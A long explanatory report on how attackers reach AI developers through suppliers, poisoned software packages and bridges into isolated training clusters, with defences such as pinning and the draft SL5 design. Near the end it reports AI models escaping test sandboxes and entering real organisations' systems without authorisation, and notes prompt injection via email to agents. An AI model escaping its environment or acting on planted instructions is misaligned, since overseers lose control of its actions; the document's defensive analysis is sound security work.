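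PwC and BAE Systems considered it highly likely that the group was based in China, partly because its working hours and choice of targets were consistent with this. In December 2018 the American government charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleges that they worked with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security and that the campaign reached victims in at least 12 countries. China rejects the allegations, and Reuters thought it unlikely that either man would ever face an American court.

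The indictment also describes an earlier campaign, starting in about 2006, in which the group broke directly into more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. Its interests included computer processors, satellites and communications. If the allegations are right, APT10 had been stealing technology for years before it found a more efficient way to do it.

### Repeated break-ins at Hewlett Packard

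The fullest account of a provider's struggle with these hackers is about Hewlett Packard, whose services business passed to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and then, in 2017, to a new company called DXC. For that account, Stubbs and colleagues interviewed 30 people involved in the Cloud Hopper investigations and read hundreds of pages of company documents, court filings and intelligence briefings.

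Hewlett Packard first found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012. Outside experts traced the infections back to at least January 2010. The security team carried out an operation to remove every foothold it knew about at the same time, but the hackers came back. This cycle went on for at least five years.

The intruders often copied large amounts of data shortly before they were due to be removed, which suggests they may have known it was coming. They also repeatedly took whole directories of passwords and other login details, enough to impersonate hundreds of employees. By late 2016, the company had counted up to 122 compromised systems that HPE managed and another 102 that were due to go to DXC. DXC says that since it was founded, no hackers have had a material impact on it or on the customers whose systems it controls.

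The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, an HPE client, suffered five intrusions between 2014 and 2017. Its security staff repelled a wave of attacks in 2015, but in September 2016 they found that the hackers had returned, and this time they could see that the hackers had come in through Ericsson's connection to HPE. Even if Ericsson removed the hackers from its own network, they could return through HPE's, which Ericsson couldn't clean.

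The hackers at Ericsson altered logs and deleted some files, so the company couldn't always tell what they were after. Sometimes they seemed to want project schedules, and at other times they took publicly available product manuals. Some intruders at other clients got lost and grabbed files apparently at random, and one source compared them to "drunken burglars". The people who steal access and the people who use it may differ in skill.

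At least seven other large providers were victims, including IBM and Fujitsu. Computing, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, also lists Canada's CGI and Finland's Tieto as victims, and Philips and Deutsche Bank among the affected clients. The break-ins are much more certain than how much the hackers stole. Huntington Ingalls, which builds American nuclear submarines, says it is confident that nobody breached its data through HPE or DXC. IBM said it had no evidence of losing sensitive corporate data.

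As with Volt Typhoon, the intruders may have re-entered repeatedly over the five years rather than kept one lasting foothold, but the effect on a client like Ericsson was much the same.

### What providers told their clients

Stubbs and colleagues found that service providers withheld information from clients because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. In 2015, investigators discovered at least four Hewlett Packard machines dedicated to Sabre, a travel-booking company, sending large amounts of data to an outside server. Two former HPE employees said managers restricted their own investigators' access and warned them not to tell Sabre everything. HPE says it worked diligently to protect its customers, and Sabre says it lost no traveller data.

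In a 2016 memo, HPE's lawyers told staff not to discuss one investigation with anyone outside it, so colleagues who might have recognised the intruders couldn't help. The US government asked providers to pass its warnings on to their customers, but some didn't. "We can't force their hand," said Jeanette Manfra, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security.

To protect itself, a client needs details such as which of the provider's accounts the hackers used and when. Without those details, it doesn't know which passwords to change or which of its own records to search.

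Secrecy was only part of the problem. According to Computing, HPE was so overwhelmed that it missed the hackers re-entering its clients' networks and gave those clients the all-clear. A contract can require a supplier to report what it knows, but that would not have prevented the false reassurance, because HPE didn't know the hackers were back.

### RSA

A supplier can also endanger a client whose network it can't enter. In 2011 many companies used SecurID, from the security company RSA. Each employee carried a token that displayed a constantly changing login code, calculated from a secret number called a seed. Anyone with a copy of the seed could calculate the codes without the token, though they might also need the employee's PIN.

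Hackers got into RSA that March with a phishing email that exploited an unknown flaw in Adobe software. According to eWeek, RSA would say only that the hackers had taken information related to SecurID. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, published ten years later, says Chinese spies stole the seeds.

RSA confirmed in June that somebody had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin (ITPro, *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*, 2011). Accounts differ on how far the attackers got. eWeek reported that they had breached Lockheed's network but taken nothing, while RSA's security chief said that no attack on RSA's customers had succeeded (SiliconANGLE, 2011). Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens. A critic quoted in Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed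 Hack* said that RSA had told its customers too little for them to protect themselves.

Cutting RSA's connections to Lockheed wouldn't have prevented this, because the hackers didn't need them. A developer therefore needs to consider what information its suppliers hold as well as what they can log in to. The attack came only about two months after the theft, but the seeds would have stayed useful for as long as Lockheed kept the old tokens.

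### Digital escorts

Microsoft's "digital escort" system created a security risk without anyone hacking in. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because the department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, the engineer described the work, and an American escort with a security clearance pasted the engineer's commands into the system.

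The escorts often lacked the knowledge to judge the commands. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one said. A former Microsoft engineer pointed out that a harmful program with a harmless name would have got past them.

Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that it had told the government about the arrangement. A former vice-president who helped design the system said other safeguards, including activity logs, kept the risk minimal. Within days of the story, Microsoft announced it would stop using China-based engineers for this work (The Japan Times, 2025). ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the department. The plan mentioned neither China nor foreign engineers.

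In September the Pentagon banned the practice. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon's new rules also require escorts to understand the technology they supervise, and providers to record each command along with the names of the escort and the engineer. A law passed that December extended the ban to people in Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon opened an investigation into whether any of the China-based engineers had done harm, but wouldn't tell ProPublica about its progress. The reporting established that Chinese intelligence had an opportunity, but no one has publicly shown that it was used.

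### Who can get into an AI developer's systems

An AI developer may have dozens of suppliers with some access to its systems or secrets. The table lists typical arrangements, which vary by developer.

| Supplier | What it can usually reach | What an intruder there might do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Machines that store and run models | Copy files, or weaken the barriers between customers |
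| Data-centre operator | Buildings, cables and hardware | Alter a device or connect a new one |
| Identity vendor | The login system | Log in as a member of staff |
| Security vendor | Software with high permissions on most machines | Run programs on those machines or silence alarms |
| Data-labelling firm | Training tasks, instructions and examples | Learn training methods or tamper with data |
| Evaluation contractor | Unreleased or restricted models | Use those models |
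| Analytics company | Customers' names and contact details | Write convincing phishing emails |

The most worrying known incident for algorithmic secrets happened at Mercor, which pays experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach linked to a compromised software package (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code.

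The stolen files may reveal how several developers choose and label their training data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept working with the company. Neither Mercor nor its customers have confirmed that training methods leaked. If the methods did leak, a single break-in exposed secrets that several companies spend heavily to keep from one another.

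Information exposed in the Mercor breach seems to have helped outsiders reach a restricted model within weeks. In April 2026, members of a private online forum began using Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to Bloomberg's reporting, as relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from what the breach had revealed about Anthropic's past practices. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence the access went beyond the contractor's environment. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but information stolen from one supplier seems to have made access through another more useful, even to hobbyists.

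OpenAI lost less when hackers broke into Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The exposed data included users' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords, access keys or conversations, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Mixpanel discovered the attack on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days later. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

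In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the second time they came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. They took datasets and billing information, and in the first attack also customers' secrets (passwords and keys that programs use).

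*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes three customers that traced their own incidents to Fireworks. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its AI agents. Some of those records still contained login details, which led to a tampered add-on in the copy of an online marketplace that Cursor keeps for its users. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid login to read driving-licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. Notion found that the exposed data included its customers' conversations with its AI.

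Attackers also target companies that provide login services for other companies' software. One of them, WorkOS, disclosed a hack in November, according to Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026). Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic that autumn also went through third-party software.

None of these incidents is known to involve a state, years of hidden access or stolen frontier weights. These cases are better evidence of how exposed the suppliers are than of who else has been inside them, because a state with the same access could have kept it hidden.

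### Defences and their limits

Using fewer suppliers lowers the risk. If each of 30 suppliers had an independent 3 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 15 suppliers it would be about 37 per cent. The 3 per cent is invented, and real breaches aren't independent, since many suppliers use the same software and cloud services.

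A developer can also encrypt its data with keys that only it holds, so an intruder at a storage company would get files they can't read. This works well for backups, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so the computer's operator may still be able to reach the weights. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, but the developer then has to trust the chip's design and manufacturer instead.

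With time-limited access, a technician requests permission for each job and loses it when the job ends. If the technician needs four hours a month, the access exists for about 0.5 per cent of the time, and a stolen password is useless for the rest. But an intruder who controls the technician's computer can wait for the next job, and another month's delay won't deter a state that has already waited two years. The developer can make this harder by requiring its own engineer to approve each job and check the commands, but that engineer must understand the commands better than Microsoft's escorts did.

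Separate accounts and machines for each client limit how far an intruder can spread. Many of the compromised machines at HPE served several customers, so breaking into one machine could endanger all of those customers. Separate accounts also let a client see which technician did what and close one account without stopping all support. The protection fails if the intruder takes over the system the provider uses to create and manage those accounts.

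David advises companies to limit every key they give a supplier to specific data and network addresses, and to send the supplier as little data as possible. Cursor's case shows why both matter, since its key led to records containing more login details.

Clients can also look for leaks without relying on the supplier to report them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos put decoy login details into two million AI prompts. The decoys raise an alarm when someone tries to use them, and these alarms exposed breaches at three companies that host AI models. The experiment also found that customers' instructions not to keep their data had not been followed. Decoys only catch intruders who try to use them, so they're less likely to catch a spy who only reads the data.

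When a supplier turns out to be compromised, the developer has to be able to disconnect it quickly, and David recommends practising this in advance. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks, and OpenAI dropped Mixpanel altogether. A developer would find it much harder to drop the cloud company whose buildings hold its training cluster.

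## How do attackers plant code in software that a developer will later install?

Attackers can alter a program before its maker publishes it, so that customers install the malicious code in a normal update. The SVR did this to SolarWinds' software after more than a year inside the company's network. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years winning the trust of the volunteers on a software project before adding a backdoor to it. The attacks known to have reached AI companies were much quicker. In 2026 hackers poisoned several widely used pieces of software for a few hours each, and malicious code from two of these attacks ran inside OpenAI.

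### From source code to an update

Engineers rarely write a whole program themselves. They use packages, ready-made code for common jobs such as compressing files or fetching web pages. The packages a program needs are called its dependencies. Packages have dependencies of their own, so an engineer who lists ten may end up installing hundreds. Python programmers, including most AI researchers, usually download packages from a public index called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm.

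A package's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, approve changes to it and release new versions. They keep the source code, the version that people write and read, in a repository. A build system turns the source code into the files that users install. Many publishers sign these files with a private key, and the user's computer checks the signature before installing an update.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since someone with the key signed it, but not that the file matches the source code or that the source code is harmless. If an attacker changes the program before the publisher signs it, the publisher signs the malicious version and customers' computers accept it.

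### SolarWinds

The SVR altered Orion, a SolarWinds program that many American government departments used. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* traced the intrusion to September 2019. The company later found that the hackers had been in its internal systems for at least nine months before a test they ran in October 2019, so GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US Congress's auditors, dates the break-in to as early as January 2019. SolarWinds couldn't establish exactly when or how the hackers got in.

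In the October test, the hackers checked whether they could insert code into Orion. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that SolarWinds sent the altered version to customers in an ordinary update and that nobody noticed. On 20 February 2020 the hackers began inserting a real backdoor, which investigators later named SUNBURST. SolarWinds released the versions containing it between March and June. The hackers then removed their code from SolarWinds' systems.

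CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the investigation, describes in *SUNSPOT* a hidden program on the build server that watched for the start of an Orion build. The program first checked that one source file was the version it expected, because a mismatch could have broken the build and made engineers investigate. It then swapped that file for a version containing the backdoor, and put the original back when the build finished. An engineer who read the repository would therefore have found nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the finished Orion software with its valid certificate.

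Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the hackers went on to break into fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update. Others ran Orion on servers with no internet access, so the backdoor couldn't contact its operators. The hackers chose their targets, including nine federal agencies, from the remaining customers, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. They then forged login tokens to reach some victims' cloud accounts.

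The attackers broke into less than 0.6 per cent of the customers that downloaded the update. An AI developer's risk would be higher than that, because a state would be far more likely to target it than most of the other customers.

The hackers' restraint also helped them stay hidden. At least two customers had asked SolarWinds about suspicious activity that the company now thinks may have been related to the attack. SolarWinds investigated one case with the customer and two security companies, but they didn't find the backdoor. It learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, after the security company FireEye detected an intrusion in its own network.

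The SolarWinds breach is the best-documented case of pre-positioning at a supplier. The SVR spent at least 13 months inside SolarWinds before it inserted the backdoor, and CrowdStrike concluded that the hackers understood how the company built Orion before they wrote the program that tampered with the build. A customer that searched its own network for intruders in 2019 would have found no trace of the operation, because the hackers were still only in SolarWinds' network.

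### XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils didn't require breaking into a company. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, then contributed other useful work.

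In April 2022, other accounts began to complain that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited the work and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else online, so the attackers probably invented these people to pressure Collin. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

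Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, hiding the main part in files that looked like test data. Compression programs are tested partly on deliberately damaged files, which reviewers can't read the way they read code. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archive, the bundle that makers of Linux systems download, but not in the public repository. On some Linux systems, the backdoor changed how the computer handled SSH, a standard way to log in to servers remotely, and let the attackers run commands without logging in.

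Andres Freund, a software engineer who isn't a security researcher, discovered the XZ backdoor by accident. SSH logins had slowed from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, and a tool that checks memory use was reporting errors (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Freund traced both problems to XZ and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux systems and few ordinary servers.

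Neither Jia Tan nor Collin answered questions from The Intercept (2024), and nobody has publicly established who ran the Jia Tan account. More than two years of careful, apparently unpaid work is easier to explain if a state was funding it, but there is no public proof that one was.

The attackers' work was also nearly wasted. In late February 2024, a programmer proposed a change to another part of Linux that would have removed the connection between XZ and SSH that the attack relied on. One security researcher has speculated that this made the attackers hurry.

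### PyTorch

In December 2022, an attacker used a trick called dependency confusion against PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. PyTorch's nightly version, a test version that its developers update every day, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own index. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index for Python packages, and the standard installation program installed PyPI's copy instead.

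PyTorch warned that anyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux through that program between 25 and 30 December had received the malicious package. The package collected the computer's name, the username, the settings that programs read when they start (which often include passwords and access keys), the user's SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from their home folder. Its code ran only if a program loaded the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default. The stable version of PyTorch was safe.

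The attack was quick and opportunistic. The attacker didn't have to break into PyTorch or gain anyone's trust, and PyTorch removed the dependency within days. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reports that the package's creator denied any bad intent and said they had deleted the data, which nobody has verified. A stolen SSH key can keep working for years if its owner doesn't replace it, so even a brief attack could give an intruder lasting access.

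A year later, researchers from the security company Praetorian showed how an attacker could alter PyTorch itself. As Willison (2024) explains, they first corrected a typo in the project. This made them recognised contributors, so PyTorch's system then ran code they submitted without a person's approval. Some of that code ran on build machines that kept files and programs from one job to the next. From these machines, Praetorian says, the researchers could have added code to PyTorch's main repository and published malicious releases, but they reported the weakness instead. Nobody is known to have used it maliciously, but an attacker who did would have gained much the same power as Jia Tan by correcting one typo rather than working for two years.

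### Attacks on AI companies' software in 2026

The breach at Mercor, the training-data supplier, began with LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. People download it about 3.4 million times a day. The hackers reached it through Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security flaws:

1. In late February, an autonomous AI bot stole a powerful access token from the Trivy project, according to Integrity360.
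2. On 19 March, a hacking group called TeamPCP used access left over from that theft to publish a malicious version of Trivy.
3. LiteLLM's build system automatically downloaded the newest Trivy to check its own code. The malicious scanner copied LiteLLM's passwords and tokens, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes.
4. On 24 March, the hackers used these to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

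PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM after about three hours, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. People found the malware because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash their machines. Trend Micro argues that the hackers might still be collecting passwords if they had written better code. Mercor told Nolan that it was one of thousands of affected companies.

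Hackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. This time they started with a leaked master key that nobody had cancelled, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Arghire reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that they used stolen tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person's approval gives little protection if the attacker can also log in as that person.

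The attack with the clearest link to a state was on Axios, a popular JavaScript package. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributes it to a North Korean group, which took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions. Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach* reports that the malicious versions were available for only about three hours on 31 March, but the first infection came after 89 seconds.

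An automated OpenAI system downloaded and ran a compromised version of the Axios developer tool. The system signed the company's Mac apps, including ChatGPT, and had access to the certificate that marks them as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably failed to steal the certificate because of when it ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway, since a thief could have used it to make malware look like an OpenAI app.

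Six weeks later, malicious code got into OpenAI again. On 11 May hackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. The malware spread itself to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral. It infected two OpenAI employees' computers and stole what the company calls "limited credential material" from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no sign that the hackers took other code, altered its software or used the stolen credentials. The repositories also held signing certificates for several OpenAI products, so the company replaced them.

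After the Axios attack, OpenAI had sped up its rollout of rules that would have blocked such new packages, but the two computers didn't have them yet. A developer that tightens security in stages will have gaps like this until it finishes.

OpenAI's accounts are self-reported, although it hired an outside company to help with both investigations. Neither incident is evidence of a lasting intrusion. The malware in both attacks spread widely and was easy to notice, so it lasted only hours. A state that wanted a foothold could use the same route to plant a program that was harder to notice and stayed inactive except at a few chosen companies, as the SVR did with SolarWinds.

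Attackers have continued to publish malicious versions of other packages. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes one such attack in September, and its *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes another in October.

### Which defences would have worked?

**Pinning** means installing one exact version of a package, ideally identified by its digital fingerprint, until an engineer decides to change it. Pinning LiteLLM would have protected its users from the March attack, and pinning Trivy would have protected LiteLLM itself. According to PyPI figures relayed by lilMONSTER, 40 to 50 per cent of users hadn't pinned their versions. Pinning doesn't help once an engineer approves a malicious update, as SolarWinds' customers did.

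**Delayed adoption** means waiting several days before installing a new version, in the hope that someone else finds any malicious code first. Willison (2026) called it probably the best current defence. A one-week wait would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM, which were available for about three hours, and the fake PyTorch dependency, which stayed up for five days. The first backdoored release of XZ went undetected for 34 days and that of SolarWinds for about nine months, so a one-week wait would have stopped neither. Waiting also delays security fixes, and an attacker could call a malicious version an urgent fix to persuade companies to skip the wait.

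**Reproducible builds** produce identical files whenever someone builds the same source code in the same way, so an independent party can rebuild a program and compare the result with the published version. This would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, since the source code in the repository was clean. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different login details for each, and compares the results. The comparison would have exposed the XZ backdoor only if the rebuilder had started from the public repository, since building from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. As a maintainer, Jia Tan could also have put the script in the repository, where it would have been easier to notice but the comparison would not have revealed it.

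**Provenance records** are signed statements of which build system made a package and from which source code. If users' computers had required them, they would have caught the fake PyTorch dependency, because the attacker couldn't have produced a record from PyTorch's real repository. They failed in the TanStack attack because the hackers ran their code inside TanStack's real build system, which gave the malicious packages genuine records. SLSA (2026), which sets a widely used standard for these records, noted that they accurately described a compromised build.

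**Isolated builds** prevent one build from affecting another and keep signing keys out of reach of the code being built. SLSA's stricter level requires this isolation, and according to SLSA's analysis, meeting that level would have blocked the TanStack attack. Isolation would probably have hindered the SolarWinds hackers too, if each build had started on a fresh machine without their hidden program. It wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who supplied the malicious files as a trusted maintainer.

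| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | PyTorch nightly | LiteLLM, March 2026 | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Only until the customer upgraded | Only until the user upgraded | Yes, with a fingerprint | Yes | Yes |
| One-week delay | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with an independent build | Yes | Yes, if built from the repository | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance record | No | Probably not | Yes | Probably | No |
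| Isolated build | Probably | No | No | Probably | Yes |

Simple monitoring would have helped in the TanStack attack, where provenance records failed. According to SLSA, TanStack's build system reported failures for both runs that published malicious packages. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack instead heard about it from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026).

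AI-assisted review is harder to judge. After the SolarWinds attack, CrowdStrike tested the hackers' build-server program on a machine-learning model it had released in September 2019, months before the hackers made the program. The model identified the program as malicious with high confidence, but CrowdStrike was testing its own product on a file it already knew was malicious. An AI reviewer reading Orion's repository would not have found the backdoor, because it wasn't there. For XZ, a reviewer could have compared the release archive with the repository and flagged the changed installation script. Today's models could probably do this well if given both the archive and the repository.

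Attackers can also test their code on the same models and revise it until it passes. Amazon has seen attackers begin to probe AI systems that work with code, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Packages chosen by AI

A coding agent that needs to read an unusual file format may find and install a package within seconds. Its human supervisor may check that the finished program works without looking at what the agent installed. Trend Micro notes that advanced coding agents are among the programs that depend on LiteLLM.

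A model can also output a package name that is slightly wrong or that belongs to no real package. If an attacker has registered that name, the agent may install the attacker's package. This resembles the PyTorch attack, except that the attacker would have to predict the model's mistakes instead of learning the name of an internal package.

Using many agents also makes short attacks more likely to succeed. Suppose hackers poison a package for three hours. An engineer who installs its latest version once a month, at a random time, has a chance of 3/720, or about 0.4 per cent, of installing the malicious version. If 400 agents each do the same independently, the chance that at least one installs it is 1 − (1 − 3/720)⁴⁰⁰, or about 81 per cent. Waiting a day before installing new versions would reduce this to zero, as long as someone elsewhere found the malware in time.

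AI could reduce the number of dependencies too. If an engineer needs only one small function from a package, a model can often write it in a minute, and the company no longer has to trust that package's maintainers. The new code may have flaws, but an outsider can't change it later with a package update.

A developer can control what agents and people install by keeping its own store of approved packages and blocking downloads from anywhere else. It then has to check each new version only once, and it can apply the same waiting period to everyone before a new version is installed. The store itself becomes a valuable target for attackers, particularly if the developer later uses it to supply software to an isolated training cluster.

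## Could a foothold in the office network reach a later isolated training cluster?

To reach a training cluster that has no link to the office network, an intruder would need a person, a storage drive or a piece of equipment to carry their code across. Stealing a model would also require a way to bring it out. Attackers have carried code into isolated networks many times. Getting terabytes of model weights out of a well-built one would be much harder, but unpublished methods and code take up far less space.

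### The draft SL5 design

The most detailed public design for an isolated training cluster is the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though neither necessarily endorses the whole document.

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, is where the developer builds, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. It has no connection to the internet or the ordinary office network. It can cover several sites, including offices where researchers work, as long as encrypted links join them. On each link, two devices from different manufacturers encrypt the traffic in turn, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it.

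This network contains the weight enclaves, each in a single facility. They hold the systems that need the weights, such as those that train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Only code that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and researchers can't write and try out code there. Experiments that AI models design and run take place on confined machines in the outer network. Hardware limits the speed of each enclave's outbound link, and anything too large for that link has to travel on encrypted storage media.

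The whole SL5 network is in secured rooms modelled on those governments use for classified work. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned there, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

An intruder starting from the office would therefore have to cross the air gap and then the enclave's boundary, and cross both again to take anything out. But this is still a draft, and a developer in a hurry might build a cluster with only some of these protections and still call it isolated.

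### The clean source principle

New servers don't make a cluster secure if old computers control them. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* sets out the clean source principle, which requires "all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the object being secured". A security dependency is anything that can control the object. If an office laptop can change the cluster's settings, anyone who controls the laptop can change them too, so the cluster is no more trustworthy than the laptop.

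The laptop may take updates from a management server, which an administrator runs from an office account, and a help desk may be able to reset that account's password. An intruder who compromised the help desk could then take over the account, the server and the laptop in turn, and from there reach the cluster, even if the cluster itself has no flaws.

Microsoft notes that most large companies have many thousands of these control relationships, some of which form loops. Companies break the rule constantly, according to SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025). SpecterOps has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells software for mapping such connections, but the F5 and Microsoft intrusions also suggest that large companies often don't know which of their systems can reach which others.

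The principle also applies to the past. Moving a server into a locked room doesn't undo a compromise from last year. A developer worried about an old intruder has to ask what has controlled each component since it was made, as well as what controls it now.

### Possible bridges into the cluster

**Shared logins.** Microsoft found in reviewing its own systems that an intruder who takes over an identity used across all of a company's environments can gain access to all of them. If the cluster accepted tokens from the office identity provider, an intruder with a stolen signing key could forge one. The air gap prevents this because the cluster has no connection to the office login system. The developer then has to set up a second identity provider, with new keys and accounts instead of copies of the old ones. The draft also requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, so one stolen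 identity wouldn't be enough.

Many companies make administrators go through a jump server to reach sensitive systems. But the IT website Petri points out that a jump server is only as safe as the computer used to reach it. An intruder on that computer can wait for the administrator to log in and then use the open session. Doing administrative work in a virtual machine on an everyday laptop has the same weakness. It is safer to do that work directly on a well-protected computer and use a virtual machine for email and browsing.

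Some evidence suggests that giving administrators separate machines works. According to Microsoft's *Using Zero Trust principles to protect against sophisticated attacks like Solorigate* (2021), customers with tight limits on permissions, including dedicated computers for administrators, protected their key resources even after the SolarWinds hackers had entered their networks. The SL5 draft goes further by requiring every computer with access to the SL5 network to be inside the secured rooms, so nobody can administer the cluster from an office laptop.

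An air gap can't close off imported code and data as a route into the cluster, because researchers need to bring in both. Under the draft, outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated systems screen it, people review what those systems flag, and data that fails is rejected. In the enclaves, the signing rule also blocks any code that the developer hasn't approved.

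Developers can unknowingly approve malicious code, as Linux distributors did with XZ Utils. An intruder might also get their own code signed if the machine that builds or signs it is on the office network. Under the clean source principle, that machine needs as much protection as the enclave. The outer SL5 network is easier to get into because researchers there can run some code without a full human review. Training data is even harder to check than code. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening for poisoned data is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

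Malicious code that gets in this way has to work largely on its own, because its makers can't send it commands over the internet. They must guess in advance what it will find, and they can guess much better if they have spent years reading the cluster's plans in the office network.

An intruder who can read the purchasing department's email can learn when new equipment will arrive, which could help a state alter it on the way. If engineers use office laptops to set up new network switches before installing them in the cluster, the intruder might also be able to change the switches' settings.

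The draft deals with part of this by requiring AI chips to reject any firmware (built-in software) that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an attacker fully controls the server. The developer must also inspect critical components and test a sample of the chips. A chip altered during manufacture could still bypass the other protections, and sampling can miss altered chips if there are only a few. If someone has altered five chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the developer tests 500 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵), even if testing detects every altered chip in the sample.

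The developer also has to air-gap the cluster before installing anything on it. If engineers connect the cluster to the office network for a week to load its software, an intruder can plant code that stays on the cluster after they disconnect it.

An engineer might spend the morning in the secured rooms and the afternoon at an ordinary desk. The ban on wireless devices keeps a compromised phone out of the secured rooms, and the two-person rule makes it harder for a recruited employee to smuggle a drive out. But neither rule can stop the engineer from remembering a training method and describing it to someone at home. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

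An AI agent that could both read office email and start training runs would connect the two networks. An intruder could steal the agent's login details or hide instructions in an email for it to read. A real air gap rules this out, since each network would need its own agents. Software barriers are less reliable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and entered the real systems of three organisations without authorisation.

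The Record reports that Anthropic's models used a path that someone had left open by mistake. More worryingly, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In both cases a route to the internet existed, so the models hadn't crossed a true air gap. But OpenAI's staff had presumably thought the environment was isolated enough, and a developer might make the same mistake about a cluster separated from the office network only by software rules.

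### Air gaps that attackers have crossed

Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, is the best-known malware to cross an air gap. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant, where the equipment that ran them wasn't connected to the internet. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, using a Windows flaw that ran its code without anyone opening a program. It could then do its damage without further instructions.

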